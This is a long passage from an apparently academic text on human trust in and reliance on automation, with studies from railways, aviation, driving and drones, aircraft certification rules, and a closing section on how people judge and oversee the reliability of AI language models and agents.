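Laboratory participants usually have little experience of the system they use. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied experienced British railway signallers who supervise Automated Route Setting (ARS), a system that sets routes for trains from the timetable and decides which train gets priority when some are late. ARS does not show which route it will set next. Signallers use their experience to decide when to step in, and can disable ARS on one section of track or set a route before it does.

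A researcher observed 21 signallers in four control centres, usually once each for 90 minutes, and recorded what they were doing every five seconds. On average they spent 48 percent of the time monitoring and 9 percent intervening. Time spent intervening ranged from 1 to 19 percent, even though signallers on the same workstation had almost the same traffic. The signallers then rated 19 statements about the system.

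Their answers suggest good resolution. They all agreed that ARS performed well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral, so a questionnaire containing only the statement "I trust ARS" would have hidden this difference.

Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least with the five who intervened most, judging each against others on the same workstation. Those who intervened less reported more trust and were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also rated ARS higher on feedback and on some statements about predictability, reliability and faith. The two groups did not differ in how competent they thought ARS was. Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical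 systems.

The first half of that conclusion is promising, but the evidence is limited. The comparison involved only 13 people. If the researchers compared all 19 statements for each of monitoring, intervention and time away from signalling, they would expect about three significant differences by chance, and they found nine. The signallers also rated their own understanding, and Sarter and Woods's overconfident pilots show that self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test. A single session may not represent how a person usually works, because one signaller intervened far more on one day than on another, even though the workstation was the same and was reportedly running smoothly both times.

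The second half is harder to accept. Everyone judged the same system and agreed it worked well in normal operation, so ratings of competence could hardly distinguish those who intervened often from those who didn't. Competence might still matter a great deal if ARS got worse.

The study also did not measure whether each intervention was necessary. Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse, but a signaller who set a route by hand might have prevented a bad decision by ARS. To assess whether trust was calibrated, the researchers would have needed to know what ARS was about to do and whether the signaller's choice was better.

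### Confidence displays, feedback and prompts

Designers can try to better calibrate operators' trust by showing them how capable the system currently is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and an aid for detecting and handling ice on an aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence.

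Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. An earlier experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, shows why judging the aid's accuracy matters. In it, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches, some with an icing aid and some without. Accurate information helped, but pilots who received inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially when the display gave commands.

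These results are more encouraging than those of the vehicle-selection experiment, in which accurate confidence labels did not improve students' decisions. The pilots may have benefited because they could see how the aircraft responded and change their minds, whereas the students made one choice per mission. Confidence displays are probably most useful when operators can test the advice while they can still change their decision.

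#### Feedback after every decision

Another approach is to let operators learn from results. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to judge whether an image contained more orange or more blue. An automated assistant made a recommendation, and participants learned the correct answer after each of the 300 trials. The assistant's reliability rose from 50 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points for one group and fell from 100 to 50 for the other.

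Participants' trust did not follow these changes, even though they had enough information to notice them. The group that began with the reliable assistant trusted it more throughout. Both groups performed better when the assistant was more reliable, which suggests they continued to rely on it. By the measure in the weather example, the resolution of their trust was close to zero.

Holland and Neyedli suggest that feedback stabilised trust, but their experiment had no group without feedback, so it can't show this. The experiment does show that feedback on individual decisions may not be enough. Participants had to keep a running count in their heads to notice a drop from 80 to 70 percent, and nothing they could see marked the change. A display that kept the count for them, separately for each condition, might work better. It could show an operator, for example, that the system had been right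 in 14 of its last 20 uses in rain.

#### Prompts when people rely on the wrong choice

In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) intervened only when a person's choices suggested misplaced trust. Their method compares the automation's chance of success with the person's. It infers over-trust if the person keeps choosing the automation when they are more likely to succeed by hand, and under-trust if they keep working by hand when the automation is more likely to succeed.

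They tested only over-trust. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes, either by checking each image themselves or by leaving it to the drone. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell from 90 percent to 50 percent, while manual inspections remained more than 80 percent accurate on average. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's reliability. Participants in four of the five groups also received a prompt if they chose the drone during the storm and had chosen it at either of the previous two checkpoints.

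| Prompt | Manual choices in good weather | Manual choices in the storm | Accuracy in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a prompt, people barely changed their behaviour, despite the dark sky, the thunder and the indicator. The written warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. People who saw it also distinguished potholes from clear road significantly better than those who got no prompt, although the differences in accuracy were not significant.

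The experiment is good evidence that a timely prompt can change behaviour when a continuous display does not. It is weaker evidence about trust, which Okamura and Yamada inferred from people's choices and did not measure separately. Some participants may have had a good reason to stay with the drone, because they had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints and automatic inspection was faster. By the experimenters' estimates, someone who used the drone in good weather and inspected by hand after that would have needed about 520 seconds. The results exclude the 78 of 194 participants who did not inspect enough checkpoints in time.

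The weather also never improved, so participants may have learned that the drone was bad in storms, which would be better resolution, or only that it was bad. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to make the weather sunny again and see whether people returned to the automation.

A prompt also depends on detecting when the person would do better than the system. Okamura and Yamada could set the drone's reliability themselves, but a real system would have to estimate its own. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, had this problem with a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal tasks. Their software estimates how far the user trusts the chatbot and how trustworthy the chatbot is, then issues a warning if the gap is too large. When they examined 144 steps from 15 sessions, they found that the trustworthiness estimate started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence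 about the task at hand. In the weather example, such a system would start from 90 percent even in the rain and detect no problem with operator A.

### How trust falls and returns after a failure

Ebinger and colleagues tracked trust through a failure in more detail. Their 40 participants took drives of about 15 minutes in a simulated car that steered and kept its speed while they watched videos, though they remained responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how well they drove.

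Drivers responded to the added risk. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on the seven-point scale. They took control 3.3 times on average, up from 1.3, and spent 27 percent of the time looking at the video, down from 42 percent. The experiment can't show whether they were reacting to the rain, the swerving or the money.

In the third drive the car twice swerved strongly into the next lane, for about 20 seconds each time. For half the drivers this happened early enough to show how trust recovered. It dropped immediately after the first failure. Ten seconds after the end of the second it was already rising, and it went on to recover fully during the drive. Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, then went back to their earlier level about as quickly. (Taking back control is a separate skill, which "Designing for the detection of failures and recovery from them" covers.)

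Ebinger and colleagues regard the slow return of trust as a drawback, because drivers miss the benefits of the automation in the meantime, and they recommend helping drivers recalibrate their trust. But it isn't clear that trust should have returned at all. The car had left its lane twice in 33 kilometres, and drivers had no information about its limitations. A few minutes of normal driving is weak evidence that such a fault has gone away.

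How far trust should recover after a failure depends on the cause. Trust should return fully if a repair removes the fault, but if a car swerves only where lane markings have worn away, trust should return on well-marked roads and stay low on the others. Ebinger and colleagues cite research in which failures damaged trust less when drivers had an explanation. A useful explanation would also tell drivers where the failure could happen again, so that they become less wary only where the car is safe.

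### Is trust the right thing to measure?

Some researchers would rather measure reliance directly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice and argues that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or may have to rely on a system they distrust.

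Counting accepted advice is not enough either, because people may accept correct advice that only confirms what they already thought. In 20 of the 22 studies, people decided first, then saw the advice and could change their minds. This lets researchers calculate two shares, as about half the studies did:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
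- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with advice that is right 80 times. In those 80 cases, the person's initial answer is right 56 times and wrong 24 times, and the person switches to the right answer in 12 of the 24. Relative AI reliance is therefore only 50 percent. The person ends up with the right answer in 68 of the 80 cases, or 85 percent. That figure makes their use of the advice look better than it was, because it includes the 56 answers that were already right.

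These measures suit an adviser better than an autopilot, because a pilot can't decide what to do at every moment before seeing what the autopilot does. Having to decide first may also make people think harder than they would at work. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and researchers had not agreed on a common set of measures.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object to calibrated trust as a general aim. They imagine a hiker at a fork on a foggy trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The hiker's trust in the tool's claim was well calibrated, but the more important decision was whether to choose a path at all, instead of waiting, turning back or asking someone more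 experienced.

They argue that calibration makes sense only if there is a correct answer to compare the advice with, and if the goals and options are already settled. In many decisions the goals and options are not settled, and the tool may even change what the user wants. In such cases, they propose that people and AI work together to define the goals, identify the options and decide how to choose between them.

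This is a fair criticism of using trust calibration for every decision. It applies less to the systems in this section, where the drone either finds the pothole or misses it and the car either stays in its lane or doesn't. But operators of such systems can also face an open-ended problem in an emergency. The Qantas crew set aside their list of alerts and asked what still worked, and well-calibrated trust in each alert would not have led them to ask that. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. They also acknowledge that judging a decision by its process is difficult, since few people would call the injured hiker's choice a success.

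The main defence of measuring trust is that attitudes still predict behaviour. Trust predicted manual control in the pasteurisation plant, especially when combined with self-confidence, and signallers who trusted ARS less intervened more. Walker and colleagues cite a study of automated driving that found a strong relationship between stated trust and how often drivers checked the road. But studies do not consistently find such a relationship. Ebinger and colleagues cite several that found a correlation between trust and monitoring and others that did not, and Balfe and colleagues found no difference in trust between the signallers who monitored most and least.

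Designs should therefore be judged by how much operators rely on the system in each condition, because changing only their trust ratings doesn't prevent accidents. Ratings are still worth collecting, since they can help explain why operators rely on a system too much or too little. They can also be collected earlier. A manufacturer can't observe how operators use a system in fog until they encounter fog, but it can ask them beforehand how often they expect the system to be right in those conditions and correct any overestimates.

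## Designing for the detection of failures and recovery from them

Automation can fail even when operators' trust in it is well calibrated, and they must then return the system to a safe state. Recovery has four stages: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, choosing a response and carrying it out. Designers need to know at which stage operators get stuck, because a louder alarm won't help a pilot who has noticed a problem but can't explain it. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, interviewed 30 staff at three control centres for its Recovery from Automation Failure Tool, a method for analysing how people are likely to recover from such failures.

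| Stage | What transparency can add | What universality can add | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | The difference between what the operator commanded and what the system is doing | An abnormal response stands out, because the normal one doesn't vary | The operator carries on as before |
| **Diagnosis** | The active mode, the failed inputs and any correction the automation is making | Fewer possible explanations | The operator's actions would suit a different fault |
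| **Choice** | Which functions still work, and what each option would lead to | A remedy learned in one condition works in others | The operator knows the cause but picks a remedy that doesn't address it |
| **Execution** | Confirmation that the system has accepted the action | The control does what it always does | The operator means to do the right thing but gets an unexpected result |

Alarms can detect only some problems. EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, points out in guidance published with its *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* that a system often cannot detect what the crew intended. It can't warn a pilot who has selected a wrong but reasonable altitude. The pilot has to notice the mistake, so the display has to show the selected value where the pilot regularly looks.

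An alarm may also report the result of an error without revealing the error. If a pilot accidentally switches off a hydraulic pump and the display reports low pressure, the crew may start looking for a leak. A message that the pump is off would lead them to the cause more directly.

### A time budget for recovery

Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute, about 33 feet per second, and the autopilot fails to level off at the target altitude. This table uses invented times to show how far past the target the aircraft climbs before the pilot has responded.

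| Stage | Plain display | Height gained | Display that shows the cause | Height gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 4 seconds | 133 feet | 4 seconds | 133 feet |
| Diagnosis | 6 seconds | 200 feet | 2 seconds | 67 feet |
| Choice | 1 second | 33 feet | 1 second | 33 feet |
| Execution | 2 seconds | 67 feet | 2 seconds | 67 feet |
| **Total** | **13 seconds** | **about 430 feet** | **9 seconds** | **300 feet** |

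A display that shortens diagnosis by four seconds could keep the aircraft clear of traffic 500 feet above, even though it will climb somewhat further while levelling off.

The pilot would save more time by not diagnosing the problem at all. Without the six seconds of diagnosis, the response takes seven seconds, during which the aircraft's altitude changes by about 230 feet. The MD-88 captain who passed his assigned altitude did something like this when he pressed the altitude hold button. He didn't need to know why the capture had disarmed, because the button would level the aircraft off anyway.

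Detection can take far longer than the other stages. The crew that climbed past 27,000 feet at about 300 feet per minute took about five minutes to notice, by which time they were 1,500 feet too high. Diagnosing the problem four seconds faster would have reduced the overshoot by 20 feet, but if they had noticed within ten seconds, they would have been only about 50 feet too high at that point.

A budget also depends on whose response times the designer uses. Werfelman (2023) describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. If test pilots completed the whole response in 13 seconds and airline pilots took twice as long, the aircraft would climb about 870 feet before the airline pilots finished. Designers should therefore base the budget on the system's slower operators and on a scenario they don't expect.

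### Recovering without a diagnosis

Pilots often skip the diagnosis. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) had 12 Boeing 747-400 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight. The copilot was secretly working with the experimenters, and the flight included difficult events that tested how well the pilots understood and used the automation. The researchers then traced the steps each pilot took to handle disturbances to the flight path.

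Pilots generally completed the flight successfully but varied considerably in how they coped. Poor feedback delayed detection, which let the disturbances become more severe. Pilots rarely tried to diagnose the cause, partly because of gaps in their knowledge and partly because they had little time.

When time is short, pilots can sensibly skip the diagnosis, and designers should provide a remedy that works for many causes. A gap in the pilot's knowledge is more worrying because it remains after the aircraft is stable. The fault may then return, as MCAS's inputs did on the Lion Air flights.

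An interface can help operators postpone diagnosis by keeping a short record of what the automation did and why. For example, the MD-88's autopilot could have shown "altitude capture cancelled: vertical speed changed" until the crew dismissed the message, so that they could level off first and read it afterwards.

The study involved only 12 pilots and one type of aircraft, and its events were meant to be challenging, so it doesn't show how often pilots skip the diagnosis in service. The copilot's secret role also removed some help that a real colleague might have given.

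### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Automation that does more of the work may leave its operator less prepared to take over. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested this by combining 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Automation has a higher degree if it does more of a task or takes over a later stage of the work. In a hospital, for example, automation could flag abnormal symptoms, then diagnose the patient, recommend a treatment, and finally give it through an automatic pump.

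The experiments measured such different things that the researchers compared rankings instead of scores. For each experiment, they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They then averaged the results.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
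| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and worsen performance after a breakdown. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. The effect was much stronger in experiments where some systems only analysed information and others also chose an action. In these experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers suggest that people stay more aware of the situation if they choose actions themselves. They advise keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever poor performance after a return to manual control would be a serious concern.

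The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Six experiments compared automation on either side of the boundary between analysis and choice, and only two, both by Manzey and Onnasch's own group, measured performance after a breakdown. Of the nine experiments behind the overall figure of −0.34, four found no penalty. The researchers also tested only for an effect in the direction they expected. Testing in both directions would have given a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

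The experiments also provide little evidence about trained operators or partial failures. Most participants were students, and none had practised with automation that failed, although such practice makes people check automation more carefully. Manual performance was measured during complete breakdowns, when people knew they had to take over. In a partial failure, the automation keeps running but does the wrong thing, so the operator has to detect the failure before taking over.

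Rankings also show the direction of an effect but not its size, which a designer needs to know. Suppose that in 10,000 uses, more automation prevents five routine errors. The automation fails once, and the chance that the operator mishandles the failure rises from 10 to 40 percent. On average, the added automation therefore prevents five routine errors and adds 0.3 mishandled failures. This is worthwhile only if a mishandled failure does less than about 17 times as much harm as a routine error.

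Researchers disagree about how far the pattern applies to real workplaces. The human factors researcher David Kaber was concerned that individual experiments showed inconsistent trends. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and researchers should derive design principles from observations in complex settings. Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* and argues that simpler or more elaborate versions can address some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

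Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts are a good reason not to use −0.34 to predict how a licensed crew will perform, but they don't show that the crew would avoid the penalty. A designer who wants to automate the choice of actions should make the automation fail in a realistic simulator and compare how operators cope with each version.

#### Can better displays reduce the penalty?

Onnasch and colleagues found no evidence for the expectation that a display that keeps operators informed makes it easier for them to take over, but they had too few experiments to rule out a benefit. Skraaning and Jamieson found that nuclear crews benefited from displays of component-level automation, but not from displays of an automated start-up.

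Neither result shows whether displays narrow the gap between more and less automated systems. To find out, an experimenter would have to test each degree of automation with both a plain and an informative display, and make the automation fail in every case. Until someone does this convincingly, designers shouldn't automate more decisions on the assumption that a better display will compensate.

### Ways back to a safe state

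Designers can also make it easier to choose a response and carry it out, which are the last two stages of recovery. The five main ways to do this differ in how much the operator has to know and how much of the system must still be working.

**Undo** requires little diagnosis, because the operator only has to realise that the last action was a mistake. EASA mentions it as an example of a feature that helps crews manage their errors. But undo only restores the settings and doesn't reverse their effects. If a pilot selects the wrong altitude and the aircraft descends 1,000 feet, undo brings back the old target, but the aircraft still has to climb. Undo can also confuse an operator if the automation made the most recent change, so the interface should show exactly what undo will reverse.

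Some actions can't be undone. On many aircraft, for example, a crew that disconnects a generator drive can't reconnect it in flight, so a guard covers the switch. EASA warns against adding too many such protections, because they can delay an urgent action, and crews find ways around the ones that annoy them every day.

**A simpler fallback mode** gives the operator fewer rules to remember. An autopilot that can no longer follow a programmed route might still hold a heading and an altitude. This works well if operators also use the simple mode in normal operation, because otherwise they have to remember rarely used rules while handling the failure. The fallback also must not depend on the part that failed.

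**A known safe state** requires even less from the operator. A train can usually stop, and many industrial processes can shut down. But a car that stops in a motorway lane is in danger, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. A designer therefore has to check that the chosen state is safe in each operating condition.

**A staged handover** gives the operator time to take over. In the fuel leak that Norman described, the autopilot could have shown how much it was correcting, waited until the pilot held the control wheel, and then reduced its correction over several seconds. Throughout the handover, the display would have to show how much control the pilot had. A staged handover also requires working automation, so it would not have been possible on Air France 447, where the autopilot had lost the airspeed data it needed.

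**Manual control that works the same in every mode** lets the operator act before finding out which mode is active. It is especially useful after an automation surprise, when the operator may be wrong about the mode. But it relies on manual skill, which Bainbridge expected operators to lose, and it may remove automatic protections that would have helped.

A sensible design would combine these approaches. It would give the operator one familiar action that stabilises the system in any mode. The operator could then undo a mistake or move to a simpler mode, and would have more time for diagnosis after that. If the automation fails slowly, a staged handover can come before these steps.

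#### When the fallback changes the controls

A fallback can add a second problem if it changes what the controls do. Suppose a drone normally holds its position when the operator releases the stick. If it loses its satellite signal, it enters a fallback mode in which releasing the stick only levels it, so the wind can carry it away. The operator sees a warning and lets go of the stick, because that has always stopped the drone. In a wind of 5 metres per second, the drone could drift 50 metres in ten seconds.

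The operator now has to detect and diagnose the drift while dealing with the lost signal. The drift may also mislead the operator about the original fault, because it looks like a motor or steering problem, and trying to fix the steering may make things worse. The loss of stall protection on Air France 447 created a similar risk, since a familiar input could now stall the aircraft.

The best solution is to keep the familiar action safe, even if it becomes less precise. The drone could use a camera to hold its position roughly, or land when the operator releases the stick. If neither is possible, the warning should describe what the control now does ("Releasing the stick will not stop the drone") instead of only naming the mode. Operators should also practise the fallback without advance notice, because the habit they must overcome is strongest when they are surprised.

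### What aircraft certification requires

Aviation regulators have turned much of this into law. In the United States, 14 CFR 25.1302 covers the equipment that crews of transport aircraft use from their seats. As of August 2026, its text had not changed since the FAA adopted it in May 2013, according to eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to a range of standards in the same part of the regulations.

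The rule assumes a qualified crew trained to use the equipment. It has four main requirements:

- **Controls and information.** The crew must have what they need for their tasks, in a clear and usable form. Where safety depends on it, they must also be able to tell what effect their actions have had.
- **Predictability.** Any behaviour of the equipment that matters for operating the aircraft must be "predictable and unambiguous".
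- **Intervention.** The crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task.
- **Error management.** As far as practicable, the equipment must help the crew manage errors that one can reasonably expect in service. This excludes errors of manual flying skill, malicious or reckless acts, and errors caused by violence or threats.

The European counterpart, CS 25.1302, dates from 2007 and is worded almost identically. It excludes errors of manual flying skill and otherwise assumes the crew acts in good faith. The American guidance, the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), is meant to match the European guidance but isn't mandatory, so manufacturers can propose other ways to comply.

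#### How close this comes to universality and transparency

EASA interprets "predictable" to mean that crews can remember enough about how the equipment will respond to their actions or to a changing situation to operate it safely. Exceptions to its usual behaviour are acceptable if the crew can reasonably be expected to know about them and recognise when they apply.

The guidance still favours uniform behaviour. EASA recommends few modes and few mode transitions. It also recommends that the action for engaging or disengaging a mode should not depend on which mode is active, how other controls are set or what state another system is in. The 737's altitude hold switch, which does nothing once the autopilot is following the glideslope, seems to conflict with this advice. Any inconsistency in the information on the flight deck should be obvious or announced.

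For transparency, EASA wants displays to show what an automated system is doing, is trying to do and will do next. The system should also tell the crew, as appropriate for the task, when it nears the limit of its authority. The autopilot gave no such warning during the fuel leak.

But this part of the guidance does not cover systems that run with little or no human interaction, such as yaw dampers, which reduce side-to-side swings of the nose. EASA also writes that internal logic the crew doesn't need to know about should be "transparent to them", using the word in its see-through sense. This is reasonable for a yaw damper that works, but a manufacturer may, as with MCAS, put a system in this category after considering mainly its normal operation. Designers should work out what crews would see and have to do if a system failed before deciding what crews need to know about it.

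#### How manufacturers show compliance

A manufacturer starts by relating each feature to the crew's tasks and judging how new, complex and interconnected it is. It then agrees with the regulator on which requirements apply and how to show that the design meets them. Newer and more complex features need stronger evidence. To provide evidence, the manufacturer can compare the design with an approved one, describe it, analyse it, or try it out in a mock-up, simulator or aircraft. EASA distinguishes evaluations, which the manufacturer may run on an unfinished design without the regulator present, from tests, which use equipment that conforms to the final design and which the regulator attends.

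For error management, EASA accepts any of four approaches, roughly in order of preference:

1. The crew can detect the error or recover from it.
2. The effects of the error are evident, and the crew can still fly and land safely.
3. Guards, confirmation steps or similar measures discourage the error.
4. The system's logic or backup equipment prevents the error from having an effect.

To show that an error is recoverable, the manufacturer has to establish that suitable controls and indications exist and that crews can be expected to use them in time. EASA recommends simulator trials to test whether crews will act in time, because drawings of the controls cannot show how long a surprised pilot will take to use them.

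These trials have no pass mark, since EASA states that no validated method can reliably predict how likely crew errors are and that setting an acceptable error rate isn't feasible. A trial without errors may only mean that the scenarios were too easy. Errors may mean that the design or procedures need to change, but the scenario may also have been unrealistically hard or the pilots poorly trained. This approach reflects the state of the science, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of the manufacturer and the regulator.

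*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) examines how Boeing expected 737 MAX pilots to respond if MCAS activated unintentionally. The crews in the accidents faced several alarms at once and did not respond as the hazard assessments had assumed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB also criticised the FAA for allowing such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts.

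EASA has since proposed a structured method for validating assumptions about crew behaviour, FlightGlobal reports in *EASA demands rigour in crew behaviour assumptions during aircraft certification*. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), from an industry working group, addresses the choice of pilots for such trials. That choice matters a great deal if test pilots react almost twice as fast as the airline pilots who will fly the aircraft.

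Trials would be more informative if they set off all the alarms that a real fault would and timed the four stages of recovery separately. If pilots ran out of time, the manufacturer would then know whether to make the problem more noticeable, explain its cause better or provide a simpler remedy.

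## Applying the methods to the oversight of AI systems

A language model is an AI system that produces text in response to text. An AI agent also acts, for example by editing files or making purchases. People who supervise either one, like pilots using an autopilot, have to predict what it will do, judge when to rely on it, and recover from its errors. The methods for measuring trust and reliance need only small changes to apply here, while those for displays, training and recovery need larger ones. The exhaustive search for irregular behaviour does not work, because a language model has no list of modes to search.

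### Auditing a system that has no list of modes

Rushby's model checking still works for the ordinary software around an agent, such as the rules for which files it may open and when it must ask permission. The AI model itself, like other systems that learn from data, has no readable transition table, so the analyst has to run it many times and observe its behavior.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies criteria from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to AI agents. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, which required web browsing and work with files, and on 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data.

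Their measure of consistency is close to a measure of universality. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, it scores (2p − 1)². Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score only 0.36. Five failures out of five also score 1, because an agent that always fails at a task is predictable.

Consistency was low for every model. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to attempt a task. Over two years, accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability, a score that combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded.

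Under Byrnes and Sturton's test for cruise control, two copies of a system that look identical to the driver must respond identically. AI agents fail a test of this kind even when the operator can see the whole input. Rabanser and colleagues switched off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, but some variation remained. It can come from details such as how busy the server is, which no operator could observe or learn.

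A developer who does not know where a system's behavior differs cannot make it uniform or tell operators about the difference. The remaining option is to restrict the system to tasks that testing has covered. Designers of driver assistance face the same choice when a car cannot detect that its cameras are performing badly.

### What people infer from the answers they have seen

Nobody can try a language model on everything, so people generalise from a few answers. This works fairly well with other people, since someone who can solve a calculus problem can usually add. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people do this with language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected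 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

Most random pairs of questions didn't change anyone's mind, so the researchers favoured pairs that were likely to change people's minds. They then trained a small language model to predict how people would revise their beliefs, and used it to estimate how well eight language models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 matched expectations best of the eight if users relied on a model whenever they thought it more than 50 percent likely to be right, but worst if they required 99 percent.

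A more capable model can lead its user to make more mistakes. Suppose that one model can do only arithmetic, and its user asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics, asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 100 wrong answers out of 300.

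The example is sound, but the data support it only weakly. At the 99 percent threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, a gap of about one percentage point that could easily be due to chance in a sample of 500 question pairs. Participants also saw only one answer before revising, and the models are long out of date.

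Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, followed people for longer. They had 240 American adults work with what appeared to be one AI assistant on three tasks of ten trials each. They scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30 percent of the time at finding grammar errors, 60 percent at planning trips and 90 percent at answering questions about images. In each trial, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

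People carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Participants who ended one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy 10 points higher than others' began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher. Part of this link may exist because some people are optimistic about everything. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the new estimate when the model left out participants' beliefs. Because the order of the tasks was random, this is good evidence that experience on one task affected beliefs on the next.

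Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 80 percent of the time and is as confident in that estimate as if they had based it on ten answers. After one wrong answer, they should lower the estimate to about 73 percent, but a typical participant would have lowered it only to about 76 percent.

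Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover between tasks as irrational, which is too strict. All three tasks involved the same assistant, and an AI's poor performance on one task is some evidence about its general quality. Carryover is harmful when that evidence is misleading, as it was here, because accuracy at grammar did not predict accuracy with images.

Their results on delegation match what Lee and Moray found in the simulated milk plant. People let the AI answer more often when they believed in it, and less often when they were confident in themselves. By their estimates, a 30-point increase in belief in the AI multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.8, and the same increase in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.6. Researchers studying AI assistants should therefore keep measuring trust and self-confidence together.

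Training needs to change more. An instructor can't teach a language model's exceptions from a list, but can still test how well operators predict its performance. Operators would see a set of real requests, say which ones the model will handle correctly, and compare their answers with the results of repeated runs. The set should include pairs of tasks that look alike to people but on which the model performs differently, because operators who generalise from one task to the other will predict wrongly.

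### Are newer models more even?

Newer models are more even by some measures, though mostly not by the ones that matter most to an operator.

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a "jaggedness index". For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations the model is above or below a human average, and cap the result at 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. An index of 0 means the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every task.

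| | Mathematics | Visual reasoning | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | +1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | +2.29 | +0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is smoother because it improved most where it was weakest. This example illustrates the method, but two tasks are too few to conclude much about the models in general. Because of the cap, a model that far outperformed people on every test would score 0, even if it sometimes failed at random within each test.

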